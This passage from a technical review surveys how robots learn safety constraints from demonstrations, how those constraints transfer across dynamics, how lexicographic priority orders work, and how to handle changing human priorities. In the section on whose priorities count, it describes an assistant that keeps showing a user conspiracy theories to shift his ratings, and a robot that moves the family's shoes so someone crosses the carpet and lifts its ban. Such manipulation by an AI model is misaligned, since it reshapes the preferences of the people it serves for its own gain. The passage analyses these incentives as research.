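During training, the learner adapts to one task after another, checks how well the adapted reward and cost explain further recordings of the same task, and adjusts θ and ω so that the next adaptation works better. The penalty keeps a single demonstration from changing the cost too much. It also limits how unusual a new constraint can be, and the convergence proof requires λ to be fairly large.

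Liu and Zhu tested this on a small drone that had to fly to a destination without hitting obstacles. The destination and the obstacles changed position from task to task. The learner trained on 50 tasks and received one demonstration for each of ten new ones.

| What the learner started from | Reached the destination safely | Hit an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values trained for adaptation | 96% | 2% |
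| Starting values fitted to all training tasks at once | 71% | 11% |
| No prepared starting values | 62% | 16% |
| Prepared starting values for a reward only | 45% | 33% |

The method in the second row fits one cost function to all the obstacle layouts, much as the household pools its dry and rainy days. The result is a compromise that is right for none of the layouts, and one demonstration does not correct it enough. The learner in the last row, which learned a reward without a constraint, did worst even though it had also trained beforehand on related tasks. The methods ranked in the same order by violations on three simulated robots, where the full method broke the limits in 0% to 4% of cases and the reward-only learner in 31% to 42%.

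The guarantee for a new task depends on how closely the expert's behaviour resembles that in the training tasks. Liu and Zhu measure the distance between two experts by adding up the differences between their occupancy measures, which gives a number from 0 to 2. Suppose the training tasks are all post deliveries, four fifths of them on dry days. Ignoring the few steps that all routes share, a new dry-day task is at an average distance of 0.4 from the training tasks, and a new rainy-day task is at 1.6. The part of the error bound that depends on distance is therefore four times as large for the rainy-day task.

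So the guarantee is weakest in the rare context, where the robot most needs to change its behaviour. The method also requires many recordings of the training tasks, and someone must demonstrate the new task in that context before the robot acts. It assumes that the surroundings respond to the robot the same way in every task, which would be false if the wet floor were slippery.

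## Using a learned constraint on a different robot or in new surroundings

A slippery floor or a heavier load changes how quickly a robot can stop. The rule "do not hit the wall" stays the same, but the robot must take more care to follow it. Whether a learned constraint still works after such a change depends on whether the learner recovered the rule itself or the precautions the demonstrators took to follow it.

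Suppose a car is heading for a wall at speed v, and its brakes can slow it by at most b metres per second every second. It needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. At 10 m/s, a car with b = 5 needs 10 metres, and a car with b = 2.5 needs 20.

Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, uses a robot braking in front of a wall to distinguish two sets of states. The failure set contains the states in which the robot has hit the wall. A larger set, which control theorists call the backward reachable tube of the failure set, also includes the states in which the robot has not hit the wall yet but can no longer stop in time. Formally, a state is in the tube if, whatever policy the robot follows, some disturbance (such as wind) would take it into the failure set.

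The tube depends on how hard the car can brake. It contains every state less than v²/10 metres from the wall for the first car, and less than v²/5 metres for the second. At 15 metres and 10 m/s, the first car can still stop in time, but the second will hit the wall at 5 m/s even if it brakes as hard as it can.

### Experts avoid the whole tube

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that inverse constraint learning recovers the backward reachable tube, not the failure set.

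1. An expert who never fails never enters the tube, because failure would then be unavoidable.
2. The failure set is part of the tube, so an expert who avoids the tube also avoids failure.
3. The rules "avoid failure" and "avoid the tube" therefore permit the same policies, and the best permitted policy is the same whatever the reward.

Recordings can't be used to tell which of the two rules the expert had in mind, however many tasks they cover. The second part of the argument goes through one round of Kim and colleagues' game, with an entropy bonus for both the expert and the learner, to explain why the learner ends up with the larger set.

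1. The learner starts with no constraint, and the bonus makes it visit every state at least occasionally.
2. The expert occasionally visits every state outside the tube and never visits any state inside it.
3. The learner trains a classifier to distinguish its own states from the expert's. The best possible classifier gives state *s* the score log(ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s)), where ρ(s) is the share of time spent in *s*.
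4. This score is infinite wherever the expert never goes and finite everywhere else, so the states with an infinite score are exactly the tube.

The second step assumes that the expert visits every safe state, which real experts rarely do. Demonstrations of many tasks make this assumption easier to meet, because each safe state needs to be visited by only one of the experts. Any safe state that they all miss is learned as unsafe, which makes the constraint over-conservative.

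The proof also assumes the worst possible disturbances. In calmer conditions, an expert could cross the edge of the tube without failing, and the learned set would be smaller.

### Strong and weak controls in simulation

Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle of radius 1. The car's state was its position and heading. It moved forward at a speed of 0.6 unless its controls changed this, and disturbances could push it at up to 0.6 along each axis. An agile version could raise or lower its speed by up to 1.5 and turn at a rate of up to 1.5. For a less agile version, both limits were 0.7.

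The agile car can therefore reverse at 0.9, slightly faster than the strongest diagonal push of about 0.85. The other car can reverse at only 0.1, so its tube is larger because a disturbance can push it into an obstacle it is trying to back away from.

For each car, the researchers trained experts that knew where the obstacle was and recorded them on about 200 tasks with different starts and goals. They ran Kim and colleagues' game for five rounds on these recordings. Separately, they computed the true tubes on a grid of 8 million points with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which calculates how close the car would come to failure from each point if it did its best to avoid failure and the disturbance were as harmful as possible.

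The learned sets looked like the true tubes, and the less agile car's set was larger. The evidence is mainly visual. The paper also plots accuracy, precision and recall, but according to the caption these are measured against the failure set, which would not test whether the learner had found the tube. The researchers attribute the classification errors to gaps in coverage.

They also suggest that the difference had attracted little attention because earlier experiments commonly used agile robots. If a robot can stop or turn away almost at once, its tube is barely larger than the failure set.

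### Moving the zone to another car

A zone learned from one car can be unsafe or merely wasteful for another, depending on which car has better brakes and how the new car uses the zone. The new car could treat the zone as forbidden and plan its whole approach with a correct model of its own brakes, or it could drive normally and brake only when it reaches the edge of the zone.

| Zone learned from | New car | Plans the whole approach | Brakes only at the edge, from 10 m/s |
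|---|---|---|---|
| Strong brakes (b = 5) | Weak brakes (b = 2.5) | Safe, starts braking at 20 m as it must | Starts at 10 m and hits the wall at 7 m/s |
| Weak brakes (b = 2.5) | Strong brakes (b = 5) | Safe, but has to slow down from 20 m when 10 m would do | Safe, but brakes 10 m too early |

The dangerous case is a car with weak brakes that uses the other car's zone to decide when to brake. Planning removes the danger only if the car plans far enough ahead. Suppose it plans one second at a time and is 15 metres from the wall at 10 m/s. After a second of full braking, it would be 6.25 metres away at 7.5 m/s, still outside the borrowed zone, which at that speed begins 5.6 metres from the wall. The plan therefore looks acceptable, even though the car can no longer avoid hitting the wall.

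Qadri and colleagues analyse only the case where the new robot plans its whole behaviour around the borrowed zone, and they do not test it experimentally. They conclude that a zone from a less agile robot makes a more agile one too cautious, which agrees with the table. They also conclude that a zone from a moderately agile robot makes a less agile one too cautious. This does not follow from their assumptions, under which the more agile robot's tube lies inside the less agile robot's. A less agile robot that stays out of its own, larger tube also stays out of the smaller one, so the borrowed zone does not make it any more cautious.

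For hard constraints, Yue and colleagues prove that a learned cost prevents an agent from committing any violation that the old and new environments share. The two cars share only the zone of the car with strong brakes. At 10 m/s, the guarantee therefore does not cover the stretch between 10 and 20 metres from the wall, where only the car with weak brakes is unable to stop in time.

They also bound how badly a learned cost can misjudge the best behaviour in a new environment, assuming that the true cost stays the same and that policies visit every permitted state often enough. The bound is the larger of two terms. The first reflects how well the learned cost handles the new reward. The second grows with the square of the cost's error and with the square of the sine of an angle that measures how much the dynamics of the two environments differ.

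Earlier transfer tests, such as those by Jang and colleagues, Cho and colleagues, and Lindner and colleagues, changed the surroundings or the behaviour of other drivers but kept the same robot.

### Separating the wall from the brakes

One way to make a constraint transferable is to restrict what it can depend on. Suppose the candidate constraints depend only on position, and one of the recorded tasks is to park right next to a wall. The learner then has to accept positions close to the wall as safe, and only the wall remains forbidden. A new car can use this constraint and work out its own braking distance. Qadri and colleagues similarly suggest learning constraints from features that do not depend on the robot's dynamics. However, a learner restricted to position cannot represent a real rule about speed, such as a limit outside a school.

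They also propose recording experts with different dynamics, learning a constraint for each, and keeping only the states that all the constraints forbid. With the two cars, this leaves the zone learned from the car with strong brakes, which matches the wall more closely but still extends beyond it. The overlap shrinks to the failure set only if one of the robots can stop almost instantly or if the robots are agile in different ways.

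Pooling both cars' recordings into one dataset would be worse. The car with strong brakes can safely be 15 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, so the learner would allow this for both cars. Brake strength would then be a missing context, like the weather in the wet carpet example.

A wrong model of the expert's own robot also distorts what the learner infers. If the model overstates how well the expert's brakes work, the expert will appear to slow down early, and the learner may infer a rule about speed from a limit of the brakes. Zhang and colleagues learn the dynamics from the demonstrations and analyze how sensitive the recovered constraint is to this kind of error.

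If the robot can sense the obstacles, it doesn't need to learn them from demonstrations. Derajić writes the safety of a state as the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a correction for the robot's dynamics. For the braking car, this is the distance to the wall minus v²/(2b). A neural network learns only the correction, which can never be negative, so even a badly trained network cannot mark the inside of a sensed obstacle as safe. Only the correction has to change for a robot with different brakes.

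### From a learned set to a safety filter

The tube is more useful than the failure set on the robot it came from, because a safety filter can use it to act while there is still time. A safety filter is a program that checks each action a controller proposes and changes only the unsafe ones. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains that a robot that meets its constraints now may already be unable to meet them later, so a filter that used only the wall's position would react too late.

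Many filters use a control barrier function, B, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter makes the smallest change to the proposed action that satisfies

dB/dt ≥ −γB,

where γ is a positive number. The robot may move towards the edge, but more and more slowly as it gets closer. For the car with strong brakes, we can take B to be the distance to the wall minus v²/10. With γ = 1 per second, the filter requires no braking at 20 metres and 10 m/s. At the same speed, it requires half of full braking at 15 metres and full braking at 10. In the car with weak brakes, the same filter would require nothing at 20 metres, the last point at which that car could still stop.

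A learned constraint may work poorly as a barrier function. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) points out that the output of a yes-or-no classifier changes abruptly at the boundary between safe and unsafe states, so a filter built on it cannot distinguish safer actions from riskier ones until the robot is close to that boundary.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, October 2025) uses a learned constraint to label training data for a smoother barrier function. The method needs demonstrations, the robot's dynamics and a reference controller that steers the robot toward the goal without accounting for safety.

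1. Run the reference controller from random starting points and label the states it visits as safe or unsafe with the current constraint.
2. Train a neural network as the barrier function. It should be positive on safe states and negative on unsafe ones, and it should satisfy the barrier condition along safe steps.
3. Run the reference controller again with the barrier function as a filter, and retrain the constraint to distinguish the resulting paths from the expert's.
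4. Repeat.

The filter replaces the constrained reinforcement learning in Kim and colleagues' game. To save time, the main experiments chose actions from a grid of possible controls until the last round, and only then trained the barrier function. These experiments used one reference controller per robot. The paper describes an extension to several tasks but does not test it.

The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision and the percentage that reached the goal. ROCBF is an earlier method that treats the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe. The last column gives results for a barrier function trained with true safety labels.

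| Simulated robot | ROCBF | Learned constraint | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot that can stop at once | 0 / 9.8 | 0 / 80.6 | 0 / 86.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 5.0 / 95.0 | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 |
| Car at fixed speed | 69.3 / 6.4 | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Quadcopter | 75.0 / 0 | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 |

The learned constraint worked almost as well as true labels for the pendulum and the car, but much less well for the quadcopter. Part of that gap came from the shortcut of not retraining the barrier function in every round. When Yang and Sibai did retrain it every round, the quadcopter's collision rate fell to 9.3%, but training took about 25% longer.

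The learned constraint was also tested as a filter without a barrier function. At each step, the program searched a grid of controls, ruled out those that led to a state marked unsafe, and picked the one closest to the reference controller's choice. For the point robot, this worked as well as the barrier function. The quadcopter crashed in 24.2% of runs even with the finer of two grids, and filtering with that grid took about seven times as long to run as the barrier function.

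Results depended heavily on the cut-off score above which the constraint counted a state as unsafe. The researchers used cut-offs from 0.3 to 0.6, depending on the robot, and recommend using validation data to choose one. If validation means counting collisions, someone must already know what counts as a collision, which the method is supposed to infer. In all the tests, the dynamics were the same when the constraint was learned and when it was used.

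### Shared constraints for robots that follow spoken-style commands

*DEMONSTRATE* (Rickenbach, Lee and colleagues, 2025) learns costs and constraints for a robot arm that follows written commands such as "stack all cubes". A language model splits the command into sub-tasks, such as moving the gripper 5 centimetres to the right of an object. A planner then uses a model of how the arm moves to find a movement that minimises the sub-task's cost within the constraints.

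In an earlier system, NARRATE, the language model wrote the cost and constraints itself, guided by examples from engineers. DEMONSTRATE turns the description of each sub-task into a list of numbers, and a neural network trained on demonstrations converts these into weights on the features of the cost. Only these weights differ between tasks, and all tasks share the same constraint parameters.

To avoid confusing goals with constraints, the method uses two sets of demonstrations for each sub-task. In the first, the forbidden region does not affect the best path, so the learner can infer the cost from this set alone. In the second, the demonstrator has to go around the region, and the learner infers the constraint parameters by ruling out simulated movements with a lower cost than the demonstrated path. Chou and colleagues infer constraints the same way, but with a known cost instead of a learned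 one. Rickenbach and colleagues acknowledge that collecting two sets is cumbersome.

They trained the system on 90 sub-tasks with 20 demonstrations each, all produced by a controller in simulation. They then ran each of four tasks 50 times. The figures for NARRATE come from its original evaluation.

| Task | Success, DEMONSTRATE | Success, NARRATE | Collisions, DEMONSTRATE | Collisions, NARRATE |
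|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack four cubes | 88% | 92% | 0% | 2% |
| Lay out the letter L | 60% | 58% | 8% | 12% |
| Build a pyramid | 80% | 76% | 10% | 22% |
| Wipe a pan | 94% | 62% | 4% | 4% |

A single run accounts for 2 percentage points, so only the difference in success on the pan is large. Another system, Code as Policies, stacked the cubes in 98% of runs but did much worse on the other tasks. Collisions ended 11 of DEMONSTRATE's 200 runs and 20 of NARRATE's. The researchers do not evaluate the learned constraints separately, so these collision counts are the closest the results come to a test of them, but an inaccurate cost function could also cause a collision.

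The design keeps the constraints separate from the model of the arm's motion, so an engineer could in principle keep the constraints and swap in a different arm's model. Rickenbach and colleagues did not try this. They ran three of the tasks on a real arm of the type they had simulated, but report no success rates for those runs.

They also tested how far the system generalises, using a drawer-opening task and demonstrations of movements between 4 and 12 centimetres. The system opened the drawer by 5.8 centimetres when the target was 5, and by 8.9 when the target was 10. It did not attempt a target of 15, because a check found the task description too different from those in the demonstrations. The check compares only task descriptions, so it would not detect a heavier drawer or a weaker arm.

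## Changing human priorities and fixed priority orders

Changing the robot or its surroundings doesn't change people's priorities, but those priorities can also change over time. Suppose a family has always carried the post across the living-room carpet. In week 10 a baby starts to crawl there, and everyone takes the hallway from then on. The family has a new rule, although the house, the robot and the errand are the same.

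Liu and colleagues say that constraints that vary over time are among the hardest to write down mathematically, which seems a good reason to learn them from behaviour instead. But learning them only helps if the learned constraint changes when people do. The obvious alternative is for someone to write a lexicographic order by hand and edit it when the family's priorities change.

### How a lexicographic order works

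In a lexicographic order, a lower-ranked objective counts only among options that are best on every higher-ranked one. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define this by narrowing a set of policies in steps. Let R₁, …, R_m be reward functions in order of priority, and let Π₀ contain every policy. Then

Πᵢ = { π in Πᵢ₋₁ : max over π′ in Πᵢ₋₁ of J(π′, Rᵢ) − J(π, Rᵢ) ≤ εᵢ }.

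Each step keeps the remaining policies that score within εᵢ of the best one on the next objective. If every εᵢ is zero, the order is strict. Suppose a robot has three policies to choose from.

| Policy | Plates broken per year | Footprints on the carpet per year | Minutes per errand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 0.10 | 40 | 5 |
| C | 0.11 | 0 | 2 |

If plates come first, footprints second and time third, the first step removes C and the second removes B. The robot chooses A, although C is more than four times as fast and breaks only one more plate in a century. A tolerance of ε₁ = 0.02 on plates would keep all three policies in the first step, and the robot would choose C.

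The tolerance is measured from the best score the robot can reach, unlike a threshold in a constrained Markov decision process. In a house where even the most careful policy breaks 0.5 plates a year, no policy can meet a limit of 0.15, but policies that break up to 0.52 are still within the tolerance. Skalse and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer a priority order when nobody knows how safe an agent can be in a given environment.

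They describe two families of learning algorithm. The first keeps a separate estimate Qᵢ(s, a) for each objective, which predicts the total future reward of taking action *a* in state *s*. To choose an action, the agent

1. keeps the actions whose Q₁ is within a tolerance τ of the highest;
2. from those, keeps the ones whose Q₂ is within τ of the highest that remains, and so on down the list;
3. picks at random from whatever is left.

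The agent also sometimes takes a random action to explore, and does so less often as it learns. In one version, the update for Q₂ considers only future actions that would pass the filter on Q₁. Otherwise Q₂ would include future rewards that the agent's higher priorities will prevent it from collecting.

The tolerance τ is necessary because learned estimates almost never tie exactly, and without ties the lower objectives would have no influence. Skalse and colleagues prove that the method converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if, among other conditions, τ is smaller than the smallest difference in value between any two actions. Read literally, this condition rules out ties, so it presumably refers to the smallest nonzero difference. Nobody can know that difference in advance, so Skalse and colleagues add a weaker guarantee for any τ: in the long run, the loss on each of the top two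 objectives is at most τ/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a tolerance of 0.01 per decision can add up to a loss of 1.

The second family adjusts a single policy using multipliers. While improving objective *i*, it requires every higher-priority objective *j* to stay above k_j − τ, where k_j is the level already reached. This is constrained reinforcement learning, except that the agent finds the thresholds itself. The algorithm optimizes all the objectives at once but makes slower updates for the lower-priority ones.

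### Safety as the first objective

Skalse and colleagues tested the algorithms in three simulated environments, with safety as the first objective and performance as the second. They compared the algorithms with three constrained reinforcement learning methods and ran each algorithm ten times per environment.

In a pole-balancing task, the lexicographic algorithms all learned fairly safe policies. The value-based one earned the most reward of the safer methods, while the two policy-based ones reduced costs more and earned less. In a grid with unsafe squares, where one move in ten went in a random direction, the value-based algorithm was the safest but earned no reward. The policy-based ones were about as safe as two of the rival methods and earned the most reward.

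A strict priority order may explain the grid result. If every trip to the goal carries a small risk of slipping onto an unsafe square, the safest policy is to make no trips. For the same reason, a household robot that ranked avoiding broken plates strictly above running errands would stay on its charger, even if each errand had only a one-in-a-million chance of breaking a plate. If it were allowed an expected 0.01 broken plates a year, it could run ten thousand such errands a year.

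The third environment was a busy road junction, where the car received a reward of 10 for arriving and a cost of 1 for each collision. With every algorithm, the car collided about as often as one that acted at random, yet with most of them it still learned to collect more reward. Skalse and colleagues say that their algorithms "fail gracefully" by moving on to the second objective. A passenger would surely want the car to stay parked if it can't learn to avoid collisions, though moving on may suit a game. With a limit on collisions, the designer could at least see that no policy had met it.

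In tests on randomly generated problems, learning time grew more slowly than the number of objectives, so long lists of objectives seem feasible. The algorithms aim for a safe final policy but do not keep the agent safe while it learns.

### What a written order provides and what it lacks

A person can read a ranked list of objectives in a minute and check any decision against it. If the robot crossed the carpet, an inspector can see which actions the first objective removed, which the second removed, and whether crossing should have remained an option. The list also settles every conflict between its objectives, so no one has to state how many footprints are worth one plate. Skalse and colleagues use Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics as their example of a task with ranked objectives, because an ordinary reward function cannot easily express that one law always outranks another.

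However, only the ranking is easy to read. Someone still has to write the functions that recognise a broken plate or a dirty carpet from the robot's sensors, and if those functions are badly written, the order can be easy to audit and still be wrong. The difficulty of writing such functions led Kim and colleagues to learn constraints instead.

A strict order also keeps putting the top objective first after the robot does well enough on it. Once the robot breaks very few plates, most families would rather have the errands done faster, but the robot keeps trying to break fewer. A thresholded order fixes this by treating all policies that reach a set level on an objective as equal on that objective, so the robot can choose among them using the next one. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies this variant. If every objective except the last has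 a threshold, the order behaves like a set of constraints plus a reward as long as the robot can meet all the thresholds, and the ranking matters only when it can't.

Exceptions need more structure, such as a conditional order, in which the ranking depends on the state. A conditional order can express "keep off the carpet unless the hallway is blocked," but its author has to foresee the blocked hallway. A fixed order also has to be edited by hand when priorities change. When the baby starts to crawl, someone has to remember to move "keep the carpet clean" up a line, though the edit takes only seconds.

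### Why pooled recordings cannot restore a ban

Learned constraints would have a clear advantage if they tightened without such an edit. The family now demonstrates five trips a week, avoiding the carpet each time. In the earlier model of imperfect choice, people who can take any of the three routes cross the carpet two-thirds of the time. They would avoid it on five trips in a row by chance only about four times in a thousand, so a week of demonstrations gives strong evidence for a new rule.

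The game of Kim and colleagues, CoCoRL and MOCI all discard this evidence if the designer adds the new recordings to the old ones.

The formal version of the game begins by removing every candidate constraint under which any recorded expert has a total cost above zero. Each further expert adds a condition, so the set of surviving candidates can only shrink. A rule that penalises only the carpet fails in week 1, and nothing recorded in week 10 or week 100 brings it back. (If costs can be negative, only each past expert's policy as a whole is sure to stay permitted.)

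In CoCoRL, the safe set is the convex hull of all the demonstrations, so adding demonstrations never shrinks it. Suppose the family spent 30% of each delivery on the carpet before week 10 and none afterwards. The hull then covers everything from 0 to 30%, and a robot rewarded for speed will choose 30%. The safety theorem of Lindner and colleagues requires every demonstrator to respect the same thresholds. The old deliveries break the new rule, so the guarantee no longer applies, and the algorithm does not warn the designer.

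MOCI only considers banning states that no expert has visited, so it can't ban the carpet after the first delivery across it. Since MOCI also groups experts by type, it may well sort the recordings into people who like the carpet and people who don't. Shah and colleagues designed it to separate experts who have different tastes but follow the same rules, so it would treat the family before and after the baby as two such kinds of customer.

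None of the three methods can ban something that people used to do, although the game and MOCI can still ban places that nobody has ever visited. A single crossing permanently lifts a ban, however many detours people take afterwards, so over the years the rules can only drift towards permitting whatever anyone has ever done. This drift is bad for safety, because a false permission usually does more harm than a false ban.

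The practical version of the game is an exception, because its neural network averages over the recordings instead of filtering them. Suppose the robot itself crosses on every trip, as it would with no ban in force, and a share *q* of the family's trips cross. The average label for the carpet is then (1 − q)/(1 + q), which rises above the cut-off of 0.5 once *q* falls below one third. After nine weeks of crossing, that happens in week 28. In general, the family has to avoid the carpet for twice as long as it used to cross it, so after three years of crossing, the ban would take another six. Because of the same averaging, the network may also wrongly forbid the garden if only one errand in many goes through it, even before it has restored the real ban on the carpet.

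### Forgetting old recordings

Any of the three methods can tighten its constraints if the designer deletes old recordings, most simply by keeping only the last *W* weeks. The ban can then return once the last crossing is *W* weeks old, which is a reason to keep *W* small.

But a short window loses evidence about rare errands. If an errand comes up in any given week with probability *p*, a window of *W* weeks contains no example of it with probability (1 − *p*)^*W*.

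| Weeks kept | Errand every 2 weeks | Errand every 10 weeks | Errand about once a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6% | 66% | 92% |
| 12 | less than 0.1% | 28% | 78% |
| 26 | less than 0.1% | 6% | 59% |
| 52 | less than 0.1% | 0.4% | 35% |

A robot that keeps four weeks of recordings adjusts to the baby within a month, but it probably no longer has a recording showing that the family is allowed to enter the garden shed. Even if it keeps a full year, there is a one-in-three chance that it has no example of an annual errand. CoCoRL forbids anything outside the hull of its demonstrations, so it loses a permission as soon as the examples supporting it are deleted. At the simulated road junction, Lindner and colleagues needed about 200 demonstrations to learn policies with high returns. A family that produces 20 a week would need ten weeks to replace that many.

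Gradual forgetting works only for methods that average. If each recording counts 10% less for every week of its age, then for a family with a long history, the old crossings fall below one third of the total weight after 11 weeks. This does not help a hard filter, because a recorded crossing with a weight of 0.001 still rules out the ban.

The designer could instead delete only the recordings that cross the carpet, which preserves more of the coverage but not all of it. Under MOCI's model, a path has zero probability if even one of its states is forbidden, so the designer must delete the whole of any trip that crossed the carpet and then the garden, including its evidence about the garden. A designer who knows that the change concerns the carpet could also write the new rule down directly, so selective deletion amounts to making a hand edit through the data.

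### Finding the moment when behaviour changed

A program might find the change by itself. Change-point methods for inverse reinforcement learning divide a date-ordered sequence of recordings into *k* consecutive periods, each with its own reward function. They choose the boundaries and rewards that together make the recordings most probable. They fit a reward to every possible stretch of the sequence, then find the best division with dynamic programming, which builds the best overall solution from the best solutions to smaller parts. Fifty recordings contain 1,225 stretches of two or more recordings, so each fit has to be quick. The user also has to choose *k*.

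These methods suit people whose aims shift over time. For example, the operator of the dam on Lake Como stores snowmelt for farms downstream to use in summer. But a high lake makes floods more likely in the city of Como, and the operator can balance water supply against flood risk differently from year to year.

The same idea would apply to constraints. As in the earlier example, banning the carpet raises the log-likelihood of each hallway trip by 1.09, so starting a new period with a ban in week 10 gains about 5.5 a week. A designer who requires a gain of 10 before accepting a new period would wait two weeks, compared with 19 weeks for the averaging network. But if someone forgets and crosses the carpet once in week 12, the banned period can't include that trip, and the program has to start counting again. With a soft constraint, the period could include the trip, but the program would need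 more data to establish the change.

Some changes are temporary. A family may keep off the carpet whenever the baby's cousins visit and use it again when they leave. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* models this kind of switching by allowing several reward functions to produce a single recording. The learner infers the reward functions and the probabilities of switching between them in each state. If this model were adapted to constraints, the learner could recognise an old rule when it returns instead of learning it again.

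People may also change their behaviour because they have learned something. A new lodger might cross the carpet for a week before finding out that nobody else does. The rule already applied during that week, so the constraint learner should discount the early trips as mistakes. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Non-stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen, Bell and colleagues (2024) study a related problem, inferring the reward of an agent that is still learning its best policy. They estimate a set of policies from a few of the agent's trajectories at different points in time, then use those policies to infer the reward.

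All this work infers rewards, not constraints. It also leaves open what caused the change. Between weeks 9 and 10, the family may have adopted a rule, come to dislike the carpet, or moved the letter rack so that the hallway became the quicker route, and the date of the change alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Whose priorities count

Even a robot that detects the change perfectly needs a reason to follow the new priorities rather than the old ones. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. A learner that follows her current behaviour would order the food, while one with a fixed priority order that ranks her first instruction highest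 would refuse, and neither response is obviously right.

Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process with a variable θ for the person's state of mind, which determines how the person evaluates each step. The agent's actions can change θ as well as the surroundings. A problem is normatively ambiguous, in their terms, if no single policy is optimal under every θ that could arise. Adding the weather to the state let a robot determine when the carpet was wet, but adding θ doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because it leaves open which of the person's evaluations should count.

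In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob would at first rate this at −100, but he rates it at +100 once it has made him a believer. If each step is scored by Bob's rating at that moment, the best policy over any horizon longer than two steps is to keep showing him conspiracy theories, because the later gains outweigh the first loss. If every step is scored by Bob's initial ratings, the assistant leaves him alone. But if he is already a believer when the assistant meets him, the assistant shows him conspiracy theories forever under this second objective. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

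A hand-written order resembles the second objective because it keeps applying the priorities from the day it was written. Unlike both, the pooled methods permanently keep every permission anyone has ever demonstrated, including ones the family has since withdrawn.

A constraint that the robot relearns every week from recent behaviour is closer to the first objective, and it may create a similar incentive. Suppose the robot saves one point per trip by crossing the carpet, and loses five points by putting the family's shoes on the far side. If this gets someone to cross, and so lifts the ban, the robot recovers the five points after five trips. It has a reason to do this if it plans across several rounds of learning, but not if it plans one errand at a time. Carroll and colleagues do not analyse learned constraints, but they describe the same mechanism, in which the agent gains by changing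 the person who evaluates it.

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight ways of choosing whose evaluation counts. Each either encourages influence that people may not want or makes the agent so cautious that it often does nothing. The paper also notes that the mathematics may not show which influence is legitimate, because influence that looks unwelcome in one situation can look welcome in another with the same numbers. Someone has to decide whether the baby's arrival changed the rule for good, just as someone has to decide the ranking in a written priority order.

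### When two learned constraints conflict

A written priority order at least settles conflicts between constraints. Suppose the robot has learned to keep off the carpet and never to block the hallway when someone with a pushchair is coming. Now the pushchair is in the hallway, the garden door is locked and the post is urgent. No policy that delivers the post satisfies both constraints, and a constrained Markov decision process doesn't rank them, so it can't determine which one the robot should break.

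At the best permitted policy, a constraint's multiplier is how much reward the agent would gain, per unit, if the threshold were relaxed slightly. On the post errand, each extra crossing of the carpet would save one point, so the carpet's multiplier is 1. The errand goes nowhere near the plates, so their multiplier is zero. When the robot washes up, the plates' multiplier is positive and the carpet's is zero. The family's view of plates and carpets is the same in both cases, so the multipliers don't rank the constraints by importance.

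If an agent keeps adjusting its multipliers during a conflict, the outcome can depend on the units used to measure costs. Suppose crossing the carpet has a cost of 1 and blocking the hallway has a cost of 10, because someone measured the delay in seconds. Both thresholds are zero, and the agent has to do one or the other in each round of training. It picks whichever has the smaller product of multiplier and cost.

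- After n₁ crossings, the carpet's multiplier is ηn₁, where η is the step size, so the next crossing has a price of ηn₁.
- After n₂ blockages, the hallway's multiplier is 10ηn₂, so the next blockage has a price of 100ηn₂.

The agent keeps the two penalties about equal, so it crosses the carpet 100 times for every time it blocks the hallway. If the designer had measured the delay in units of ten seconds, each violation would count as 1 and the agent would cross the carpet and block the hallway equally often, even though nobody's priorities had changed.

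Demonstrations of real conflicts could reveal the ranking. If the family crosses the carpet whenever the hallway is blocked, the carpet rule evidently ranks lower. Five rules form ten pairs, though well-chosen questions can establish a strict order with seven comparisons. But a pooled method treats these recordings like any other crossing, so a single emergency would make the learner drop the rule on ordinary days too, unless the recording shows that the hallway was blocked and the learner can use this as context.

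### Asking people to compare

People can also state their priorities directly by comparing two recordings and choosing the more acceptable one. Liu and colleagues list a method by Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) that estimates constraints from preferences. Methods that learn from comparisons commonly assume that a person prefers recording A to recording B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(U(B) − U(A))),

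where U is the value the person puts on each recording, and they look for the U that makes the answers most probable.

Suppose the family minds one carpet crossing as much as keeping a visitor waiting for six minutes, and each minute of waiting counts as one unit of value. When asked to choose between a crossing and a three-minute wait, they accept the crossing 5% of the time. They accept it 50% of the time when the wait is six minutes and 95% when it is nine. From these answers we can estimate an exchange rate between crossings and waiting, which a strict order can't represent. Demonstrations show this rate only if such situations happen to occur. If the family still refuses the crossing when the wait is an hour, the rule against crossing is close to a hard constraint.

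Comparisons also avoid the choice between keeping stale data and losing coverage. In week 10, the robot can show the family a delivery from week 3 and ask whether it would still be acceptable. The family can reject the part on the carpet and approve the part in the garden, so the recording stays in use with a new label. Old answers still need replacing as they become outdated, but the recordings remain useful evidence of what the house and its errands look like.

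The drawback is that someone has to answer the questions, and the robot has to ask about the right things at the right time. A person who stops the robot at the edge of the carpet provides similar evidence without being asked. Liu and colleagues note a growing body of research on learning from such interventions, which also helps when people can't operate the system themselves and so can't demonstrate anything. An intervention happens at a known time and shows directly that something is forbidden. If a learner let interventions override earlier demonstrations, it could tighten its constraints after a single one, though it would then need some protection against spurious interventions, such as a child stopping the robot for fun.

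### An experiment that would compare the two approaches

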